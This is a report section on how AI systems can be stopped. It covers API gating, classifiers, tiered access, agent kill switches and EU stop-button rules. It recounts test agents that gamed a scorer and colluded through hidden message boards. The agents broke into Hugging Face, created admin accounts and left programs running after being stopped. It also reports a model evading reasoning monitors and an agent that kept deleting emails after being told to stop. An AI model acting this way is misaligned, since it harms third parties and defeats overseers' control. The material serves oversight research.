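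Organisations outside the large developers may lack even the technical means to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. In cases where an AI agent could in principle have been stopped, the technical capacity to do so was usually missing. The true share of incidents without a stop could be lower, because the original reports may have omitted some stops.

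### Why a stop should not need the model's agreement

Control Room works at the inference engine, which the research program and the model both depend on. A developer could instead try to train a model to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when a machine whose objective is to serve a person's interests would have reason to let that person switch it off.

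Suppose a system is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its user, and does not know which. It can act at once, or it can propose the action and let the user block it, in which case the result is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1
- Deferring to a user who never errs: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Deferring to a user who makes the wrong choice with probability e: ½ × 10 × (1 − e) + ½ × (−8) × e = 5 − 9e

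Deferring is better when 5 − 9e > 1, which means e must be below 4/9, or about 44%. Most people would do better than that on most decisions, so the result looks encouraging.

It depends on the system being unsure. If the system is 90% confident that the action is worth +10, acting at once has an expected value of 8.2 and deferring has one of 9 − 9.8e, where e is the user's error rate. Deferring is better only if the user errs less than about 8% of the time. A system that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if the user might err. Since the system relies on its own estimates, it would also resist if it were wrong about the action or underestimated the user's judgement.

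The game also assumes that the system values what the user values. If training instead produces a system that values only finishing its task, then being blocked is a loss for the system, even when the user deciding to block it is perfectly informed. In experiments, some current models have resisted or evaded shutdown in certain circumstances.

Training a model to accept correction is still worthwhile, because it makes the model less likely to resist being stopped. But a developer cannot be sure that the training has worked, so the means of stopping the model also has to work if the model resists. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, similarly separates research on building trustworthy systems from research on control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary.

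An external stop such as Control Room works without the model's agreement, but only while the model runs on machines where every request passes through the developer's software. If an agent copied its own weights to a rented server, the copy would keep running even if the developer refused every request on the developer's own machines. Limits on outgoing traffic and on access to the weights file therefore help preserve the developer's ability to stop the model, as well as guarding against theft.

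## API access controls

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check every request before the model answers it. These checks are more selective than cutting the power to a data centre, because they can block one customer or one request without interrupting service for everyone else.

Suppose the insurer's assistant now uses Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. A programmer at the insurer asks it to look for security flaws in the login page of the company's claims website. Developers arrange their checks differently and run some at the same time, but her request would go through roughly these steps.

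### From the key to the answer

Anthropic's server first uses the assistant's key to find the insurer's account and check that the account is allowed to use Fable 5. Anthropic can't tell the insurer from a thief who has copied the key. OpenAI lets business customers reduce this risk by listing the internet addresses they will connect from, according to Ansari. The key also doesn't identify the person typing, so Anthropic can't tell the programmer from a claims clerk, because their requests arrive through the same program.

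Providers next check identity and region. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon link requests to an account, which Ansari distinguishes from the full identity checks that banks make. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. A region check can block traffic from countries the developer does not serve, or keep the computation in a chosen part of the world. It relies on the connection and the account's settings, so someone in an excluded country may get around it by connecting through a server abroad.

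A rate limit then caps how much the account can use per minute. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest tier and 4,000 on its highest standard one. OpenAI's customers qualify for higher tiers by spending more, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000, so a high tier shows that a customer pays its bills but is little evidence of its intentions. Rate limits slow down anything that needs many requests, such as distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). They don't stop a single dangerous question, and a user can get a larger total allowance by opening more accounts.

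The input classifier is the first check that looks at what the programmer has asked. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, are always meant to be blocked.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing a working attack on a known flaw, are part of a security tester's normal job, but Fable 5 blocks them too.
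- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should go through.

The programmer's request probably falls into the third category, so she may or may not get an answer. She could add that she works for the insurer and has permission to test the website, but an attacker could make the same claim.

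If the classifier flags a developer's request to review her login page, the gate sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of Fable 5, and notifies her. Anthropic reported at launch that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Rerouting is less restrictive than refusal because Opus 4.8 can still help with many tasks, but the developer may get a worse review.

Fable 5 originally had another restriction, which was hidden from users. It weakened answers about how to build advanced AI models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Within days the company apologised and replaced the restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust, because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that hidden ones could be targeted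 more narrowly. Anthropic was right to apologise, because users who don't know that an answer has been deliberately weakened may rely on it instead of rephrasing the question or using another product.

An output check examines what the model produces, so it can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. Vendors' versions differ widely. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. OpenAI runs its own classifiers and also offers a free moderation service, which works only if the customer's program calls it. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore not specify how far a customer could turn the filter down.

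For an agent, the check has to cover actions as well as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. If it interrupts a task sent through the API, the task stops, because there may be no user to review it. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade such monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

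Logs help analysts detect attacks that no single request reveals. Ten questions may each look innocent but together amount to a plan for a break-in. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, even when a customer reaches them through another company's cloud. However, the model has already answered the questions by the time an analyst recognises the pattern.

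As a last step, Anthropic's policy allows its staff to throttle a customer's access, then suspend it, then end it permanently. If the programmer's tests led Anthropic to suspend the insurer's account, the claims clerks would also lose their assistant. Vendors can also control access by project or by key, so the insurer would be wise to use a separate key for its security work.

### Why most alarms are false

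Classifiers have to find a few attackers among a very large number of ordinary users. The following figures are invented. A developer receives 10 million requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 99% of the malicious requests and, by mistake, 0.5% of the harmless ones:

- Malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

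The classifier is right about more than 99% of requests, but only about one in 500 of its flags is correct. Reviewing a single day's flags at five minutes each would take employees more than 4,000 hours. Sending 50,000 harmless requests to a weaker model is a nuisance, but suspending the customers behind them would be far worse, so a single flag can justify rerouting a request but not closing an account.

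The developer could wait until an account has collected three flags before acting. Suppose 100,000 accounts send 100 requests each in a day. If false alarms occurred at random, about 1.4% of innocent accounts would reach three flags that day, so the developer would wrongly act against about 1,400 customers instead of 50,000 requests. An attacker who sent 100 malicious requests from one account would be caught almost at once, but one who spread them over 100 new accounts would collect at most one flag on each. In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as the insurer's programmer, so those people would be the most likely to lose their accounts by mistake.

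Adjusting the classifier to flag fewer requests would help legitimate users but let more attacks through. Anthropic instead gave Fable 5's classifiers a large "safety margin", so they also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another classifier, trained in June, that blocks one known method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases. This classifier also flags more routine coding and debugging. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, users complained after the model returned in July that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic had expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse there could be catastrophic.

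Classifiers also miss attacks. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them widely.

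### Tiered access

Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security testing and a real attack can look the same, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that receives only the request cannot determine who sent it or whether they have permission. Access controls can distinguish users only by attributes that somebody has verified, and nobody had verified users' nationalities when Anthropic received the US government's order in June.

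Under tiered access, a developer checks some customers in advance and gives them abilities that it withholds from others. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone with all its safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run important infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This division is sensible because a vaccine researcher has no obvious need for help with hacking.

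OpenAI opened its programme to more people. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos 5's predecessor, OpenAI was adding tiers that unlocked more capability in return for stronger verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it introduced two new tiers, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing. The help page from OpenAI gives the following rules in its late-2026 version:

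| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
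| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. The help page shows that this has only partly happened, because customers with only Blue approval are still subject to Astra's standard safeguards.

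An administrator at an approved organisation must still choose which employees or internal projects may use Daybreak, and the setting must also be on for each request. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has listed, so a stolen key is less useful than one without this restriction. Customers may not give Daybreak access to their own customers, whom OpenAI has not checked.

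Even so, OpenAI verifies the customer rather than each target. Under its rules, customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and are responsible for following this rule. A dishonest employee of an approved bank could point the model at a competitor's website. The access check does not verify who owns the website, so OpenAI would have to recognise the misuse from the logs or the model's behaviour.

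Tiers can also restrict a customer's service. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of its cybersecurity requests. This is a useful step between full service and suspension, particularly when the evidence against the customer is weak. But the customer may be innocent, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

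### Ansari's study of inference-time mechanisms

Most of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's September 2026 study of models in use work at or near the gate. Six monitor what happens, seven verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what a system can do. Ansari rated their readiness from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, on the same four-point scale as in the earlier study of chips:

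| Rating | Time until ready | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None; at least one major provider already uses the technology commercially | 15 | Account checks, rate limits, output filters, off-switches |
| Near-term | Roughly two to three years | 2 | Attestation that a model ran in a protected area of a chip |
| Requires R&D | Roughly five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
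| Speculative | No estimate | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

The top rating means only that a product exists. Ansari separately assessed how well each mechanism would withstand attacks by developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each with low, medium or high capability. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service.

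None of the controls was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because its requests never reach the developer's API. Only three gave even partial protection. One was rate limiting, on the grounds that even such a state must use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That assessment seems generous, since a state with the weights and enough data centres could do without the platform.

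Fine-tuning defeats only the safeguards built into the weights. Limits in the harness still work unless the fine-tuner also controls the harness. Account checks, separate classifiers and suspension still work as long as the model stays on the provider's platform. Ansari rated each mechanism as a whole and gave no credit for the parts that still work. Ansari therefore rated off-switches inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner, even though a provider can close that person's account whatever the weights contain.

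The entry on off-switches covers four powers: limiting access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a version of a model with advance notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari rates the entry as currently deployable. The evidence includes Anthropic's sequence of throttling, suspension and termination, the vendors' published procedures for retiring models, and Google's procedures for revoking access to certain advanced models. These support the first three powers, but none is a procedure for shutting down a whole platform. Retiring a model after months of warning is weak evidence that a developer could stop one in an emergency. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is better evidence that a developer can quickly end a service for everyone.

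A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The other two differed by one step, and the second rater was stricter both times. Ansari reports this as a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. The unweighted kappa was 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Seven ratings are too few for either number to be reliable. Both disputed mechanisms are among the 15 rated as currently deployable, so the total would be 13 if the second rater was right. The second rater did not check the 240 judgements about adversaries, which are arguably the more important part of the study.

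### Identity checks, privacy and access

Better identity checks would let a developer relax its classifiers for people with a good reason to ask. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. A refusal can leave a hospital's security team without help while an attacker uses another tool. As with cloud accounts, verification also makes suspension more effective.

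These controls considerably reduce privacy. A developer that collects passports or face scans and also stores prompts can connect a named person with questions about an illness, a lawsuit or an employer, and so could a thief who broke into its systems. Anthropic promises to log every time its staff read the retained data, to use the data only for safety, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Ansari considers checking individual requests legally closer to monitoring communications than to financial reporting, and finds it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's data-protection rules allow enough checking for effective enforcement.

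Identity checks also favour established organisations. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but Daybreak Red is open only to approved businesses. A freelance security tester, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, may need the same access as a bank's security department but have no company to vouch for them. An AI developer could accept references from professional bodies or the software's owners, though someone would have to check those references.

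It makes more sense to verify only the users who want the most dangerous abilities, because requiring a passport from everyone who wants a letter summarised would impose these burdens on millions of people for very little safety. Even then, verification helps only while those abilities are hard to get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has them, a refused user can switch to that model. Anthropic applies a similar test to software flaws. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest.

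## Applications and AI agents

When a developer closes an API account, any agent using that account loses access to its model. Most of the agent's other parts belong to the deployer, and some of them keep working without a model.

Suppose the insurer turns its claims assistant into an agent that pays approved claims. A scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times, launches the harness at two o'clock each weekday. The harness sends the model its instructions and the list of claims. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to look up a bank account or send a transfer. The harness carries out the request with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the agent's memory and calls the model again. The loop continues until no claims remain. When the list is long, the agent starts sub-agents that each handle part of it.

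| What the agent needs | Who can take it away | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Developer or hosting company; deployer, by withdrawing the key | New decisions | Scripts that need no model; the whole agent, if the harness switches to another model |
| Credentials | Deployer's administrator; the bank or database that accepts them | Access to that system, at once or when the token expires | Access through any other credential |
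| Tools | Deployer; the tool's owner | One kind of action | Requests that the tool has already accepted |
| Memory | Deployer | The agent's record of unfinished work | The loop itself, which may repeat finished work |
| Scheduler | Deployer | Future runs | The current run |
| The running process | Deployer or compute provider | The loop on that machine | The next scheduled run, sub-agents elsewhere and valid tokens |

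Deleting an agent's memory can make matters worse, because without a record of which claims it has paid, the agent may start again from the top of the list.

### What outlives the process

Ending an agent's process stops its loop on that machine, but the scheduler will start a new copy at two o'clock the next day. Many systems also restart a program within seconds, whether it crashed or somebody stopped it. Sub-agents may be running on other machines with their own tokens, in which case they will keep paying their share of the claims after the main agent has stopped.

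An agent's tokens can outlast its process because the bank or database decides whether to accept them, and ending the process does not notify it. Okta, which sells software for managing accounts and permissions, offers a "kill switch" that stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. To use it, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its tokens. Tokens the agent already holds may work until they expire. The switch is manual, so strange behaviour by the agent does not trigger it.

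Some agents start in response to an event, such as the arrival of a new claim, instead of at a fixed time. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects event triggers firing repeatedly on the same records, alerts the customer, and can disable the trigger. ServiceNow designed it to prevent wasted spending, but it would also keep a faulty agent from starting again. ServiceNow has advised customers to end a workflow already in progress by canceling it from a panel beside the record. This doesn't require an administrator, which helps because the person handling the record is often the first to notice a problem.

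### Agent identifiers

To revoke an agent's access, an administrator must first know which access belongs to it. An agent identifier is a unique label that links an agent to its owner, permissions and log entries. The insurer could give one identifier to the payment agent as a product, and separate ones to each run and each sub-agent. An administrator could then use the product identifier to stop every copy at once, or the others to stop only the fourth sub-agent of Tuesday's run.

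A label alone is weak evidence of an agent's identity, because any program can send any name. It becomes useful when each agent also has a credential that no other agent or person uses. If the payment agent uses an employee's login, the bank's log will attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and revoking the login will lock her out too.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem with shared credentials. Many of the company's research agents used a single credential for an internal store of software packages, and they used this access to leave messages for one another. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each machine identity as few permissions as possible, using credentials that expire quickly and monitoring how machines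 use them. Short-lived credentials help most when an attempt to stop a system goes wrong, because they expire even if an administrator overlooks them.

Identifiers are reliable only if the operator is honest and the credentials stay secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used logins that real users had accidentally exposed online. An identifier attached to one of those logins would have named the wrong party.

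### Tool gateways and the Agent Kill Switch

A tool gateway is a server between agents and their tools. Each request passes through it, so an administrator can apply permissions, keep logs and block calls in one place. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a switch that turns off a customer's whole gateway, for people as well as agents. According to the company, the gateway then rejects every tool call, and open sessions fail at their next request. So a task that sends a payment with one call and records it with another could stop between the two.

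MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a more selective control. Its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies that customers install together on a model proxy, a server that passes an agent's requests to a model. The Rogue Agent Detection policy monitors the traffic and flags risky behaviour for the customer to review. The Agent Kill Switch policy blocks the flagged agent's access. The company claims customers can contain a rogue agent this way before it causes damage. MuleSoft supports the feature only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

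These are the maker's own descriptions, and the claim about damage depends on how quickly the customer notices and reviews a flag. The payment agent could send 20 transfers while somebody read the alert. A block at the model proxy stops an agent that reaches its model through that proxy from making new decisions, but it does not cancel a token at the bank or delete a scheduled job. The products that four companies call kill switches each act on something different: tokens, triggers, tool calls or traffic to the model. A buyer should ask which of these a product stops and who will deal with the others.

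A deployer can also put a check in the harness. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model reviews each tool call that needs special permissions before the harness executes it, and the system either asks the user or blocks the call. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging but may not carry over to future attacks, because OpenAI tested its own product against an attack it already understood.

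### Stopping halfway through a payment run

Suppose the payment agent has 400 claims to pay, at an average of $800, and sends one payment every three seconds. Ten minutes into the run, an employee sees that a claimant has received the same payment twice. By then, the agent has sent 200 payments. The bank has confirmed 197 of them, and three are still in progress.

If the employee simply ends the process, nobody at the insurer will know what happened to those three payments. If the system then restarts the agent without its memory, the agent may pay the first 200 claims again, at a cost of $160,000. An orderly shutdown would avoid both problems:

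1. The administrator blocks new payments at the bank or the tool gateway, but leaves the agent able to receive results. This comes first because each minute of delay sends out another $16,000.
2. The administrator disables the scheduler, the triggers and any automatic restart.
3. The system waits briefly for requests in progress. If the bank has still not confirmed a payment, the system marks it "unknown" and does not send it again.
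4. The administrator pauses the main agent, so that it cannot start replacements, and then stops the sub-agents.
5. The administrator copies the memory, the logs and the full list of tool calls to storage that the agent cannot alter, and only then ends the main process.
6. The administrator revokes every token and key that the agent and its sub-agents held, and disables their identities.
7. An employee compares the insurer's list with the bank's, settles the unknown payments and asks the bank to recall the duplicates.
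8. Other employees take over urgent claims by hand, so that a family waiting for hotel money after a fire does not have to wait for the investigation.

The insurer has reached a safe state when no more payments from the agent can go out, a named employee is investigating every doubtful payment, and claimants who need money can still get it. The records also make a restart possible. If each payment has a unique reference number and the bank rejects any number it has already received, a restarted agent can't pay the same claim twice, even if its memory is wrong.

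Ordinary software already waits for pending work before shutting down. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* describes a connector between a company's network and Workato's service. The connector is an "agent" in an older sense of the word and involves no AI. When an administrator stops it, it waits for pending requests to finish, by default for up to 30 seconds.

This order suits an agent that is making mistakes. If a thief controls the agent, the insurer should revoke its credentials first, because read access is enough to copy customers' bank details. This may leave more payments marked "unknown", but sorting them out is the lesser problem. The employee on duty cannot weigh this during an incident, so the insurer needs to write down both sequences beforehand and name someone who may choose between them.

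### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had no such sequence ready in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and had turned off some safeguards to do so. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

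The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

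The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's report:

| July 2026 | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes agents' credentials |
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and responded to an intrusion, source unknown |
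| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the test, and they begin stopping it |
| 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | OpenAI reports all work with the research model's family shut down |
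| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, from a pattern in the security alerts that it sorts with a language model. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had reported the attack to the police but still did not know which model was behind it.

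Hugging Face did not need to know who the attacker was, because it controlled its own servers and credentials, and refusing access works the same way against a criminal gang, a foreign government or another company's runaway test. If it had waited to identify the attacker, the agents would have had at least four more days. Its defence may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents, including every central coordinator the researchers identified, had reached the end of their runs. But other agents were still copying source code on 13 July, so the attack had not ended on its own.

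During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use a leading commercial model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests at the API because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

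The intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion's last day, partly through luck. OpenAI's investigators were following an alert about their own systems when they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

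Until then, Hugging Face had protected only itself. Agents on OpenAI's machines kept working, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. Some used key material that earlier agents had left in storage, so the earlier runs still posed a danger after they ended. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

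OpenAI then had to find the pieces one at a time. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders ended six programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked anyone from launching the test again. The last known version of the model family ran until 29 July, ten days after the alert. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents had also set up small programs that sent information back to the message board after the agents had stopped.

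OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alert on 19 July and everything that followed. Their figures for the agents' behaviour are therefore independent, though based on data OpenAI supplied. The account of OpenAI's response is its own. OpenAI says it was developing tools in August to halt tests by type of agent or task.

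### Halting an agent through what it reads

Hugging Face could block the agents but could not make them stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether an outsider could stop an agent by putting a stop signal in the text of a web page. This is a defensive use of prompt injection. If hidden text can make an agent leak records, it might also make a harmful agent quit.

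The KILLBENCH benchmark contains 250 harmless tasks and 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. The researchers gave the requests to four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one with instructions to ignore stop signals, one that also processes images, and one built on a model without its safety training. The stop signal always appeared on the second page of the task. An agent in the real world might never open that page, so the results are an upper limit on how often the signal would stop agents.

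Some agents refuse a harmful request before they see any signal. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated:

halt rate = share of tasks halted at the signal ÷ share of tasks not already refused

If an agent refuses 20 of 100 requests unprompted and halts at the signal on 40 of the remaining 80, the halt rate is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. The second column of figures comes from tests with one model, GPT-5.2, which completed 78.7% of the harmless tasks when there was no signal.

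| Type of signal | Average halt rate, harmful tasks | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a learning program selected | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best result came from the learned text, which halted an image-processing agent using Grok-4.3 in 98% of cases. Against agents instructed to ignore such signals, the same text averaged only 16%. A hostile operator can add those instructions in a minute, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well the text would work against deliberate misuse. When a model's safety training had been removed, the learned text still halted the agent in 39% of cases, while the legal warning had almost no effect.

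The damage to harmless tasks is the more serious problem. A shop that put the handwritten command on every page would turn away nearly every customer who sent an agent to buy something. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as payment settings or bulk downloads. They ran each test once and used only web agents. They measured whether an agent stopped but did not check whether it had done harm.

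Better security may also weaken the method. Developers are trying to stop their models from obeying commands hidden in web pages, and a model that ignores a thief's command will probably ignore a website owner's too. Lee and colleagues therefore treat stop signals as a temporary measure. They would prefer an authenticated channel through which a website could state limits that agents must follow, though a malicious operator would have little reason to build an agent that uses it.

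## End users, stop buttons and loss of service

A website's operator can only ask someone else's agent to stop. The person using an agent has controls that work even if the model does not comply, but most of these controls stop only that person's use of the agent.

| What the user stops | How | What ends | What the user cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response | Presses the stop button | The answer in progress | Tool requests that the harness has already carried out |
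| A session | Closes the conversation or signs out | The exchange on screen | Background tasks on the vendor's servers |
| A permission | Refuses an action or disconnects a mailbox | That action, or access to the mailbox, sometimes after a delay | Emails already sent and copies already made |
| A device | Ends the program or switches the computer off | Everything running on that computer | Anything running on a server |

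Typing "stop" into the conversation is weaker than any of these, because it works only if the model obeys. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

Other parties can shut down a hosted assistant against the user's wishes. An employer may also control a work laptop remotely, but no outside party can halt an open-weight model running on a home computer. EU law does not fill this gap, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records.

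### The stop button in EU law

The AI Act will require that high-risk systems can be stopped. Under Article 14(4)(e), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the deployer's human overseers to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build the measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. A written procedure for revoking an agent's credentials might therefore be enough.

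Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. The European Commission's *Article 26* lets banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to assume that it never has to suspend a system.

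Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems in sensitive uses such as credit assessment, but an amending law postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts systems on the market by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank could use a credit-scoring system put on the market in November 2027 for years without being subject to either duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

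Perez objects that rules like Article 14(4)(e) rarely settle who may stop a system, when they may do so, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The Act handles the first point better than he suggests, since Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give its overseers the necessary authority, competence and training. His other points stand. For the credit-scoring system, a safe state might mean returning every unfinished application to a loan officer, but the Act does not specify this. Article 26(5) also sets no deadline in hours and no conditions for switching the system back on. The Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could settle some of these questions.

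### Whether people intervene in time

A person can press a stop button only after noticing a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent defect", an error that the checks missed. Before submitting the code, participants could read it, run it and question the agent.

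Although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. This is a poor sign for another part of Article 14, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

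Programming skill helped participants fix silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

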